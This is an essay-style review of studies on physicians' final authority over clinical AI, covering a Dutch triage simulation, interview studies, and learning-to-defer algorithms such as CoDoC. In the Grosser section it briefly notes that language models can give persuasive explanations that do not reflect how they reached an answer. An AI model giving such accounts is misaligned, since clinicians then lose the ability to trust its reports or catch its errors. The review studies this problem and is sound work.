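People who argue for final authority often assume that a physician who may overrule an AI will also feel responsible for its actions. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues explored whether people do feel that way. They had seven health professionals in the Netherlands triage simulated patients, first alone and then with a software agent under each of their three designs: advice only, dynamic allocation and supervised autonomy. Other researchers have interviewed physicians, and in one case members of the public, about clinical AI. These studies are good evidence of what people feel, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the AI were wrong.

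### Sixteen patients and too few beds

Participants played the doctor in an emergency unit during a pandemic. They sent each patient to intensive care, a general ward or home, and could look up the patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness. There were not enough beds, so they sometimes had to choose who got the last one. Patients received no care while they waited for a decision, so delays made them sicker. Participants had read medical and ethical guidelines adapted from real Dutch ones, and the researchers told them to follow their own values wherever the guidelines seemed inconclusive or inappropriate.

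The paper's introduction calls the participants experienced ambulance nurses, but its methods section lists four people who had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three medical professionals who worked in a hospital, so it is unclear whether any was a physician. Each spent about two hours with an experimenter and went through the rounds in the same order: alone, with advice only, with dynamic allocation and under supervised autonomy. One person missed the dynamic-allocation round because of a technical fault.

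The experiment explored only experienced control, one of the three measurable parts of control that van der Waa and colleagues propose. Participants thought aloud while they worked, filled in questionnaires and then discussed their answers with the experimenter. No validated questionnaire on control existed for this kind of task, so the researchers wrote their own and used it mainly to prompt the interviews. Its scores are therefore rough. Participants rated both the task and its pressures as fairly realistic, at about 76 out of 100, though two thought the patients arrived too fast.

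The agents followed simple rules. The researchers built the one that gave advice by showing 16 patients to ten people without medical expertise and asking where they would send each patient if beds were unlimited. The agent recommended the most popular choice, or the next most popular if no bed was free.

### How four answers could decide who got a bed

Before the dynamic-allocation round, each participant answered four questions about whether to give priority to patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. The agents in the last two rounds both used these answers. They started with a symptom score of 3 for severe, 2 for average or 1 for mild. For each preference the participant had stated, the agents added 0.25 if the patient matched it and subtracted 0.25 if not. An answer of "no priority" did not change the score. A total of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5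 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

Suppose a participant gives priority to patients under 60, to medical staff and to people with children, and has no preference about gender. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired carpenter without children and with the same symptoms scores 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and goes home. Without the preferences, both would have scored 2 and gone to the ward. The table shows the effect of the same three preferences at every level of symptoms.

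| Symptoms | No preferences stated | Patient matches all three | Patient matches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3: intensive care | 3.75: intensive care | 2.25: ward |
| Average | 2: ward | 2.75: intensive care | 1.25: home |
| Mild | 1: home | 1.75: ward | 0.25: home |

The preferences can outweigh the severity of illness. A mildly ill patient who matches all three preferences gets a ward bed, while the carpenter, who is sicker, goes home. Under the formula, he goes home even if the ward is empty. A participant who ticked "prioritize patients below 60" may well have been thinking of two equally sick people and one free bed. The formula also leaves out general fitness, which participants could see and might have considered themselves.

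A participant also could not have guessed the effect from any single answer, because one preference alone never changes the kind of care a patient scores for. Two preferences together can only move patients up, and moving any patient down takes at least three.

The answers also affected which cases reached the human. A participant who said more about her values beforehand was likely to be handed fewer moral choices. Under dynamic allocation, the agent handed over two patients if they had the same score and only one bed was left. If a 45-year-old and a 70-year-old with average symptoms both need the last ward bed and the participant has stated no preferences, they both score 2 and she decides. If she has given priority to people under 60, the 45-year-old scores 2.25 and the 70-year-old 1.75, so by this rule the agent keeps both. She can still take them back, but the agent has classed the choice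 as routine.

Someone who answers such questions makes moral decisions about patients she has not met. In terms of the tracking condition, the agent responds to her reasons about groups, but not to any reason she might have had about the carpenter. Under the tracing condition, responsibility for sending him home leads back to her answers, so it matters whether she understood what effect they would have. A hospital that approves a rule for standing delegation is in the same position. It could first run the rule on invented patients and ask the people approving it whether they accept the results.

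### What participants said about each design

With advice only, participants felt responsible and in control. When asked whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, all seven chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, and all thought their decisions fitted both their own values and the guidelines. They liked having the computer work out survival chances while they made the decision. They took advice that matched their first thought as confirmation, and many changed their decision when it differed. The agent's advice came from the ten people without medical expertise, who had not had to ration any beds, but participants believed it represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

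Dynamic allocation felt faster to participants, and they liked concentrating on their own patients. They all said they trusted the agent with the rest, and they valued the option to overrule its allocation. One participant deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner, which is the closest anyone in the experiment came to case-by-case delegation. But most found it hard to keep an overview. The agent and the participant shared the same beds, so if the agent sent a patient to intensive care, the participant could have no place there for one of her own. Five felt they had to watch all the patients, including the agent's. The other two had seen the agent follow their stated values, so they relied on it and had more time.

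The average score for feeling responsible fell from about 4.6 with advice only to about 4.2 under dynamic allocation. There were so few respondents that two or three of them marking one point lower could account for the drop. The paper also reports seven people's views on dynamic allocation, although one of them had missed that round.

All participants were uncomfortable under supervised autonomy, where they could only watch and ask for reasons. One did not feel part of a team because of having no role in the decisions, and participants generally did not feel responsible for what the agent did. Some acknowledged that the agent was following the values they had stated. Three said they understood its reasoning, though one added that understanding did not always mean agreeing. Four had little motivation to supervise because the pace stressed them and they had lost track.

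Participants liked the advice-only design best, but different passages of the paper put the number who did at three, five or all seven. Six ranked supervised autonomy last. The seventh favoured it, but only if the human could overrule the agent, which would have made it a different design. Four were interested in dynamic allocation for the future, with a more mature agent that also supplied the statistics they had liked in the advice-only round.

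### Late consequences and unread explanations

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when they soon see the effect of what they do. Under dynamic allocation, participants could take a patient back from the agent, and they saw the result at once. Their answers to the four questions took effect only later, through the agent's decisions. Everyone valued being able to take patients back, but nobody felt that answering the questions gave them control, even when they noticed the agent complying with their answers.

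Under the scoring rule, this feeling could be far from participants' actual influence. Taking a patient back changed who decided about one person, while three answers could change where many patients went. Participants felt in control when making small interventions, but powerless while their own earlier choices were deciding most cases. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an agent could show people the later consequences of an instruction, for instance by simulating how it would behave. Such a simulation might have led a participant to reconsider the answers that send the carpenter home.

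However, the delay may not be the main reason for the difference. Supervised autonomy also took away the option to overrule, and participants complained about this. It came last and moved fastest. The session ended after one round of supervised autonomy, so nobody could correct an answer and then watch the agent improve, which is the purpose of supervising in this design.

The other main finding was that participants seldom used the explanations, although afterwards they all called them useful. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another said that under supervised autonomy, reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Participants most often asked for an explanation because the agent's decision differed from their own first judgement. A wrong answer that matched their first judgement would therefore have prompted few requests.

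The favourable opinions participants gave in interviews afterwards are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because it is easy to appreciate an explanation when no patients are waiting. Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations in the advice-only round at an average of 3.4 out of 5, not far above neutral.

Van der Waa and colleagues offer two reasons why participants skipped the explanations. Participants may have lacked time, in which case shorter or more visual explanations should help, as several of them suggested. Or they may have trusted the agent too much, in which case they would have had no reason to look at even a good explanation. One participant ignored the explanations because he thought the agent represented the views of other doctors. The researchers see possible automation bias here and point out that explanations are supposed to correct excessive trust,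 but people with excessive trust don't read them.

The experiment could not show how much harm this did, because the researchers did not plant wrong advice or report whether the people who changed their minds made better or worse decisions. Because the order was fixed, practice or tiredness may account for some of the differences between designs. The simple agents also behaved more predictably than a modern language model would. Van der Waa and colleagues presented the experiment as a first, exploratory study to prepare for larger quantitative comparisons. Its most useful result is probably that people who felt fully in control in the advice-only round changed their decisions to follow laypeople whom they mistook for doctors.

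### Physicians imagining a system

*Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) analyses recordings of 24 interviews in which physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium were asked what kind of control they wanted. The hospital's electronic records system had no decision support, so the physicians had little experience of it, but the hospital was about to switch to a system that included it. The physicians read four clinical cases with 30 statements about what a hypothetical system might do, such as blocking a prescription or suggesting a diagnosis, and thought aloud as they sorted the statements by preference.

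Almost all participants wanted the physician to keep final responsibility, but their reasons differed. Some wanted to stay in charge. One said, "I always want to do what I want." Others wanted to know what was going on and would follow a system that told them enough. A third group saw the decision as part of their professional autonomy. Few gave explicitly ethical reasons. Participants tended to start from an idea of what a physician's job is and judge the system by whether it interfered with that job.

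One physician argued that when several treatments may work, a patient benefits most from the one his physician knows best. The AI may recommend the treatment with the strongest evidence even if the physician on duty has rarely performed it, because the system lacks data on her experience. This is a good reason for her to depart from advice that is correct on average, but a hospital could give the system that data.

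Van Cauwenberge and colleagues infer what having final responsibility meant to these physicians. They wanted to feel in charge, to have a general idea of what the system was suggesting but not a full understanding of how it got there, and to be able to overrule it at all times. The researchers add that feeling in control mattered more to the physicians than actually having control. This is their interpretation of the interviews. Because the system was hypothetical, they could not compare how much control the physicians felt with how much they had.

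Many of the physicians even preferred a system that let them overrule it only if they gave a good reason, to prevent unsafe decisions. One thought that obstacles could be useful against "cowboys", meaning colleagues who think they know best. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object to workflows that require a justification only for disagreement, but some of these physicians wanted such a rule. They may have imagined it restraining other people, and they had not yet had to write justifications during a busy shift.

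Van Cauwenberge and colleagues contrast these wishes with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control. The physicians put their trust in the physician at the end of the process. Because they expected to correct the system themselves, they did not ask for it to respond to moral reasons, as tracking requires. They also did not ask for any of its designers to understand its possible moral effects. Trusting the final physician is risky if convenient advice makes physicians lazy and dependent, as several of them feared.

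Which tasks the physicians were willing to delegate also depended on their own work. They readily gave up what they considered administration and objected to automating the core of their job, but they disagreed about which tasks were which. One surgeon expected diagnosis and treatment choice to become automated but called automating surgery "impossible". Van Cauwenberge and colleagues compare the physicians to factory workers facing robots, with an income and a sense of vocation to protect. This is a reason not to treat the physicians' preferences as a guide to which tasks are safe to delegate, though their objections may still be right.

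The companion paper *An exploration of expectations and perceptions of practicing physicians* (Van Biesen, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues, 2022) reports on all 30 physicians interviewed in July and August 2021, half of them senior staff. It includes some of the same quotations, so it does not independently confirm the first paper. It adds a statistical analysis that groups physicians who sorted the statements in similar ways. Most physicians strongly disliked messages that stopped their work until they complied, though some accepted such a message if it made a prescription safer. Every group gave a favourable rating to a system that, in a complex case, suggested a diagnosis and a plan but still let the physician contribute.

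The companion paper's most striking finding is that most of the physicians were satisfied with receiving an explanation, whether or not it was correct, because it gave them "a means of control". Van Biesen and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no count. If they are right, an explanation can make a physician feel more in control without helping her notice a mistake. A false explanation could even reduce her actual control by ending her doubts. One physician reported feeling more confident when the system's reasoning matched their own, but a program can appear to reason the same way while relying on something else. In 2021 the physicians also complained that they could not argue with such a system as they could with a colleague, which chatbots have since made possible.

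### Physicians who had tried one

For *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), Samhammer, Roller and colleagues interviewed seven senior and seven junior physicians with experience in kidney-transplant care. The physicians had first tried an experimental AI that used routine data from about 1,500 patients to predict whether a patient would reject the new kidney or lose it within 90 days. They made predictions without the AI and then with it.

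The physicians' predictions did not improve with the AI. The researchers measured how well the predictions separated patients who went on to have the problem from those who did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For rejection, the physicians scored 0.64 without the AI and 0.63 with it. For loss of the kidney, they scored 0.81 without it and 0.78 with it. In its own internal validation, the AI had scored 0.83 for rejection and 0.95 for loss of the kidney. That was a different test, so the exact gap means little, but Samhammer and colleagues say that the system outperformed the physicians.

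In the interviews, the physicians described the AI as one more piece of information and said the treating physician was responsible. They did not think they had handed over any authority. Some used the AI's prediction as a starting point. Many made up their own minds first and then used the AI to question their conclusion, because otherwise, one explained, "one becomes so lazy in thinking". When the AI disagreed, they usually re-examined their own view. But some went straight back to their first judgement if they couldn't understand the disagreement, and one said she ignored predictions she found "completely absurd".

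These physicians kept their authority and used it, which was reasonable for cautious users of a new program, but it did not improve their predictions. An answer that seems absurd may be wrong, or it may reflect something the physician has missed. Samhammer and colleagues also report that the physicians' predictions were in line with the AI's. This is slightly at odds with the critical distance the physicians described, though they could have agreed with the AI without being influenced by it. The interviews can't show which answers the physicians were right to ignore, because the researchers did not compare each physician's statements with her individual predictions.

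The physicians wanted more explanation and some influence over which data the AI took into account. They also worried that younger colleagues might rely on it before developing their own instinct. That would gradually weaken physicians' control, because after ten years of AI advice, a junior physician could have the same right to overrule the AI as her seniors but be less able to tell when she should.

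For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven hospital physicians in Germany, six men and one woman, in July and August 2024. All had used an AI that helps choose antibiotics for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The interviews lasted a median of 21 minutes. All seven physicians said that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers, and all expected it to save time. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy.

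Their remarks about particular situations were less confident. Some expected physicians to lose skills or to accept the AI's answers too readily. One said that if the AI contradicted a diagnosis, "it would make me feel uncertain". Another would not doubt their own judgment at all, saying that no AI could match a physician's experience and values. Neither attitude helps much in deciding whether the AI is right in a given case. Some also expected cost pressure, and one thought health insurers would probably urge physicians to listen to the AI. Under that kind of pressure, a physician could still have the formal right to overrule the AI but find it expensive to do so.

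Grosser and colleagues based their interview questions on a model that divides physician autonomy into seven components, from control over diagnosis to control over earnings. Their main aim was to test these questions, which worked only in part. Questions about three of the components drew no relevant answers, and half of the topics that came up had little or nothing to do with autonomy. Participants also switched between discussing the antibiotic program and imagined systems. The finding that most of them feared no loss of autonomy is therefore tentative, and it concerns a program that only gives advice. Grosser and colleagues warn of two issues that the interviews did not cover: language models can produce persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, and agents that act by themselves raise further questions about oversight and delegation.

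### What members of the public expect

Physicians tend to see final authority as something they owe their patients. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked potential patients in the UK for their views. Between September and December 2024, 20 people gave interviews or filled in long questionnaires. The researchers chose a varied sample, in which 17 people considered themselves members of a minority or marginalised group. As an example, they described DAISY, a triage system for emergency departments that some of them had helped to develop. It asks patients about their symptoms on a tablet, takes measurements such as blood pressure and suggests tests and referrals. A practitioner then approves, changes or rejects its preliminary findings.

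Eleven of the 20 participants trusted medical AI with reservations or only some of the time, and four did not trust it. Participants disagreed about whether it should ever decide without a human. Some wanted a health professional to review every recommendation. One wanted a human involved in critical areas such as healthcare but would let automated systems work alone in less critical ones. Another thought some individual decisions needed no oversight. Another worried about a system deciding by itself but asked whether that was the purpose of having one. Several were comfortable with AI handling low-risk administration such as appointments, much like the physicians in Ghent.

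The two groups differed more over responsibility. The physicians in these studies mostly saw themselves as responsible, while the UK participants thought that many parties shared responsibility for preventing harm from medical AI, but that it lay mainly with regulators. The two groups were answering different questions, since the physicians were considering a decision about one patient and the public was considering the technology as a whole. Still, the public's answer fits the view that people other than the physician exercise much of the control, and it suggests that a physician's approval alone would not reassure everyone.

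Fifteen of the 20 named unequal access as a significant harm, and 11 each named inaccuracy and bias. Several feared that a system would misinterpret their accent or the way they described their symptoms. An identical twin, who can already unlock his brother's phone, imagined the system bringing up the wrong person's records. Final authority offers limited protection against such errors because they enter with the data, before the practitioner sees any findings, and the findings may look reasonable given those data. To catch the errors, she would have to talk to the patient herself, which takes up some of the time that Townsend and colleagues expect the system to save.

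## Algorithms that choose which cases go to the physician

In the Dutch triage simulation, the agent sorted patients by a rule its designers had written. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how an algorithm can learn such a rule from past cases. For each case, it needs the patient's data, the correct answer and a human expert's answer. From these it learns to make diagnoses and to recognise when the expert is more likely to be right. In this approach, called learning to defer, the algorithm decides who handles each case.

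### The rule for keeping or deferring a case

A *classifier*, h, proposes an answer for each case x. A *rejector*, r, settles whose answer counts. If r(x) = 0, the AI keeps the case, and if r(x) = 1, the case goes to the human. With y as the correct answer and m as the human's answer, the aim is to make this loss as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

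Each 1{…} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The loss counts the AI's errors only on the cases it keeps, and the human's errors only on those it passes to the human.

The best rule follows from comparing the two kinds of error on a single case. If the AI keeps the case, it should give the most probable answer, and its chance of error is one minus that answer's probability. If the human gets the case, the chance of error is one minus the probability that she is right. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a cost c(x) for the expert's time. Adding this cost to the human's expected error gives the rule to defer whenever

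P(human is right | x) − c(x) ≥ P(the AI's best guess is right | x)

Suppose a radiology department uses this rule to sort chest X-rays into "clear" and "not clear", and treats each reading by a radiologist as equivalent to 0.02 errors, so it would accept one additional error to save 50 readings. For one film, the AI gives "clear" a probability of 0.97, and radiologists are right about 95 per cent of similar films. Keeping the film has an expected loss of 0.03. Deferring it has an expected loss of 0.07, which is 0.05 for the radiologist's possible error plus 0.02 for her time, so the AI keeps it. For another film, which has a faint shadow, the AI gives "clear" a probability of only 0.70, and radiologists are right about 88 per cent of such films. The expected loss is 0.30 for keeping it and 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 for deferring it, so the film goes to the radiologist.

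The AI defers only when the radiologist's expected advantage in accuracy is greater than the penalty for using her time. If the AI's best guess has a probability of 0.60 and radiologists read about 61 per cent of such films correctly, it classifies the film itself, even though it is uncertain, because the radiologist's advantage is too small. A physician might well want to know about a film that neither of them can read reliably, if only to order a better test, but this loss does not reward the AI for telling her. The loss also penalises a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, though the general version of the method allows a different penalty for each.

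To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses. The model gives each option a share, with the shares summing to one, and training minimises −log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer). The first term rewards the correct diagnosis, and the second rewards deferring when the expert was right. They prove that the ideal solution follows the best rule. For the film with the shadow, ignoring the time deferral takes, the ideal shares are 0.70/1.88 = 0.37 for "clear", 0.16 for "not clear" and 0.88/1.88 = 0.47 for "defer", so the model defers.

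Because the classifier and the rejector learn together, the AI can specialise in the cases that experts find hard and neglect the rest. This improves the team's results as long as the neglected cases reach the expert. But if an overworked expert delegates a deferred case back to the AI, it may be the kind of case the AI never learned to handle.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, using simulated radiologists. One was always right when the X-ray showed a support device and right 70 per cent of the time when it did not. The combined system did better than either the AI or the simulated expert alone. This shows that the algorithm can find a simple pattern in an expert's strengths, though the strengths of real radiologists may not follow such a simple pattern.

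### CoDoC: deferring by confidence score

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulators clear a fixed version and manufacturers protect their code. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2023. Google funded the work and employed most of the researchers. The diagnostic programs are now several years old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what AI can currently do.

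CoDoC chooses which cases go to the clinician using only the confidence score that a diagnostic program gives each image. It learns from a set of past cases, each with the score, the clinician's opinion and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. It estimates how often the clinician and the program are right at each score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is right more often. In a hypothetical clinic, it might let the program clear every mammogram that scores below 0.2, recall every woman who scores above 0.8, and send the rest to a radiologist, who reads them without the AI. When there are few past cases, many cut-offs fit them equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped on the smallest dataset.

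The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers assess each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the result. The American test used 7,074 examinations from New York, each read by one radiologist. For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues used five commercial programs and chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for training. The programs and radiologists had to identify people who needed a genetic test for the disease.

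In the table, the first figure in each pair is sensitivity, the percentage of people with the disease whom the readers or the program flagged. The second is specificity, the percentage of people without it whom they cleared. The rows show settings chosen to raise specificity without losing sensitivity, and the Dhaka row shows the program that gained most.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC | Human reads per case with CoDoC |
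|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, deferring to two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 0.7, down from 2.1 |
| England, deferring to the first reader only | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 | 0.15, down from 1 |
| New York, deferring to one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 0.47, down from 1 |
| Dhaka, third program | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 0.26, down from 1 |

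If CoDoC had deferred cases to two readers, it would have spared about 200 women in England an unnecessary recall and cut human reads by two-thirds. The preprint's abstract reports a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, but the specificities in its results imply a reduction of about 20 per cent.

Deferring to the first reader alone saves even more work. Specificity was slightly higher than with double reading, at 96.5 against 96.1 per cent, but sensitivity was lower, at 64.4 against 67.6 per cent, which amounts to about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. Dvijotham and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the result superior to double reading. They counted a result as no worse if their statistical test ruled out a drop of five percentage points, a wide margin for a screening programme. The New York figures have a different weakness, since that test set contained only about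 30 women with cancer.

CoDoC improved three of the five tuberculosis programs but did not significantly improve the other two, which were the strongest. To find out why, the researchers gave the system an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even then, it could barely improve on the two programs. When radiologists add so little to a program's answers, using confidence scores to choose which cases they read can't produce results much better than the program's own. A hospital could run the same check before it asks radiologists to read deferred cases.

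### A third route, with the AI's advice

In CoDoC, the physician reads her cases without help from the AI. The rejector in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) can let the AI decide or send the case to a radiologist alone, but it can also send the radiologist the AI's assessment with the case. The aim is to show the AI's advice only where it tends to help.

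The researchers used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different films, so the researchers pooled their answers into one imaginary reader. They tested the system on 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The AI alone was correct on 92.0 per cent of findings, the pooled reader on 91.9 per cent, and the pooled reader with AI advice on 92.3 per cent. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0 per cent. The third route raised accuracy to 97.5 per cent and sent 38.2 per cent of cases to the human. That is an average of 0.35 wrong answers per film, compared with 1.1 for the pooled reader with AI advice.

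The best rejector did just as well when its only input was which finding was in question, and adding the image never improved it. In effect, it learned a short list of which findings should go to the AI, which to the radiologist, and which to the radiologist with advice. This is useful because a department can read such a list and argue about it, but it is closer to a fixed rule than to a judgement about an individual patient. If the same findings go to the radiologist on every film, she also has to open every film, so deferring 38 per cent of the findings might save much less than 62 per cent of her time.

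Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger collections, where the third route was accurate in 98.8 and 96.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 and 95.3 per cent for ordinary deferral, but they simulated both the AI's answers and the readings with advice. They describe their work as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, although CoDoC had already used the recorded opinions of real clinicians. They report only accuracy. Since most findings are absent from most films, a system can have high accuracy and still miss many patients who have a particular finding.

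### When the estimates are wrong

The rule for deferring compares two probabilities, and the algorithm has to estimate both. If the AI reports 0.97 confidence for a group of films but is right about only 85 per cent of them, it keeps them all. In the department from the worked cases, that means 15 errors per 100 films when the radiologists would have made five. An AI with too little confidence defers films it could have handled, which wastes the radiologists' time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns of systems that fail to defer when their model is unreliable, and advises checking the deferral rate before relying on a deferral system.

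Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite repeated findings that language models that read medical images are overconfident, and that the quality of their confidence estimates varies between specialties, which makes deferral to a physician unpredictable. They attribute this partly to models writing their diagnoses as text, because such a model calculates the probability of the next piece of text, not the probability of the diagnosis. When they instead trained a model to distribute probability over a fixed list of answers, one measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. Each test had 200 cases or fewer, and they say the results are not evidence of clinical readiness.

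CoDoC is less exposed to this problem because it can learn from past cases how reliable a program's scores are. For example, it can learn that answers scored 0.97 are right only 85 per cent of the time. But it cannot correct for a program that gives the same score to its good and bad answers. If the program scores the smoker's tumour exactly like a harmless rib, CoDoC cannot tell the two films apart.

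The relation between score and accuracy can also change when the patients change. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied the program they had tested in England to new patients at an American screening centre, its accuracy fell. After they retuned the deferral step with local cases, the combined system had a specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than the centre's radiologists and needed 55 per cent fewer reads. They report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for the combined system to outperform both the program alone and the radiologists. This is encouraging, but the hospital needs to notice the change and have biopsy results for its own patients. When the change is slow, as with an ageing population or a new scanner, there is no obvious time to retune.

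The estimate of the physician's accuracy comes from past readers, who may have been better or worse than the one on duty. CoDoC coped fairly well with this, improving the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader in the English data whose work it had not seen in training. But the same reader may become less accurate as she tires. In the worked example, the AI should pass the film with the shadow to the radiologist only if she is right about at least 72 per cent of such films. When she is tired, the best rule may be to leave the film with the AI. Some recent papers, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), deal with experts whose accuracy changes in this way.

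Human bias can enter through the records used for training. CheXpert's labels come from radiologists' own reports, so if radiologists tend to overlook a disease in some group of patients, a system trained on those labels treats the oversight as correct. Biopsy results, which CoDoC used for breast cancer, reduce this risk but do not remove it, because radiologists influence who gets a biopsy.

Combining a program with an expert can produce a larger gap in error rates between groups than either has alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a program that flagged offensive tweets. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless tweets it flagged, was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert who treated both groups almost equally, the difference was 0.03. When the program and this expert were combined by comparing their confidence, the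 difference rose to 0.449. With another expert, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined difference was 0.151. Checking a hospital's program and its physicians separately for unequal error rates therefore does not show how the two will perform together.

### Taking back a case the AI has kept

Learning to defer resembles case-by-case delegation because the algorithm considers each case separately. But the physician doesn't delegate any of these cases, because the hospital has already given the AI standing permission to decide every case that the rejector, the part of the algorithm that chooses who decides, does not send to her. The physician decides the cases she receives. She has final authority over the others only if she can see them and take them back before, or soon after, the AI's decision takes effect.

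With deferral to two readers, CoDoC cut human reads in the English data to a third of the usual number. If the deferred mammograms needed as many reads as usual, about 17,000 of the 25,856 women would have received a result that no human had checked. To supervise those results, a radiologist would need a list of them, a delay before the letters go out, and time to review them. Reading all of those mammograms would cancel the saving. Reading only the ones with doubtful scores would not help much, because the system has already used the scores to decide which mammograms to defer.

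A physician who has met the patient has the best grounds for taking a case back from the algorithm. The algorithm's estimates can account for physicians generally knowing more than the image shows, but not for one patient telling his family doctor yesterday that he had coughed up blood. Yet in the arrangements researchers have tested, the algorithm defers cases to the radiologist, and the family doctor sees only the result.

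Learning to defer with guidance also determines whether the physician sees the AI's opinion. Withholding it may protect her judgement on findings where the AI tends to mislead people. Letting her ask for the opinion anyway would allow her to undo that protection, but refusing would prevent her from requesting the AI's reasons in those cases.

Someone also has to choose how the system weighs missed cancers against false alarms. At one setting, CoDoC with two readers found 71.0 per cent of the cancers in the English group, with a specificity of 95.1 per cent. At another, it found 68.3 per cent, with a specificity of 96.9 per cent. The first setting finds about 11 more cancers but raises about 460 more false alarms. The radiologist on duty does not make this choice, which is a moral decision about what women should have to endure for the sake of the few whose cancers would otherwise be missed.

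### Readers who see only the sorted cases

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC by combining the program's answers with opinions that clinicians had given years earlier, when nobody had sorted the cases for them. The calculation assumes that a radiologist who receives a third of the mammograms would read each one as she did when she received them all.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first examined which cases three deferral methods send to the physician. In a set of chest X-rays where 3.2 per cent of the training films showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the methods deferred 10 per cent of all films but 38 to 48 per cent of those with a pneumothorax. This favours the patients who most need a physician, although the AI still handled more than half of their films. It also changes the mix of cases the physician sees.

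Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mixture of cases matters by asking 226 untrained people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some participants half the galaxies were smooth, and for others nine-tenths or one-tenth were. Participants were not told the proportions or whether their answers were right. They classified 72 per cent of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine-tenths were. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were common. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a mixture and, after a long run of one answer, switched to the other without good reason.

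Radiologists might behave differently. They know that most screening films are clear, so a long run of clear films should not surprise them. Earlier research, some of it on real mammography, found the opposite error, in which people overlook targets because they are rare. Deferral might also make the physician more alert. If 3.2 per cent of all chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, deferral at these rates would raise the share among her films to between 12 and 15 per cent. The galaxy experiment gives good reason to doubt that a reader's accuracy stays the same whatever the algorithm sends her, though it does not show which effect would be stronger.

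Old readings also cannot show how a physician would work if she knew an algorithm had sorted her cases. She might spend more time on each film because the AI had found it hard, or tire sooner because the easy films were gone. If she could open the cases the AI had kept, a retrospective test could measure how many errors the AI had made in them, but not how often she would check them.

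## Experiments on whether physicians catch and override AI errors

A physician who can overrule an AI improves the accuracy of decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the physician corrects 40 of its 100 errors. If she wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct answers, she introduces 27 errors, and the final decision is right in 91.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the AI would achieve alone. If she wrongly overrides 10 per cent of them, she introduces 90 errors and the figure falls to 85 per cent, so the patients would have done better without her check.

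More generally, let the AI be right in a share *a* of cases. If the physician corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers, then

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than *a* only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases, the physician has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. At 95 per cent, she has to be more than nineteen times as likely. The physician in the first version is about thirteen times as likely, so she would improve on the first AI's accuracy but lower the second's to about 94 per cent. The more accurate the AI is, the more selective the physician has to be to improve on it. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and a physician who orders a few needless scans but stops a fatal dose may still do more good than harm.

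To find out whether physicians' final authority improves accuracy, an experiment has to measure how often they correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. Most researchers have concentrated on the wrong answers.

### Mammograms and heart sounds

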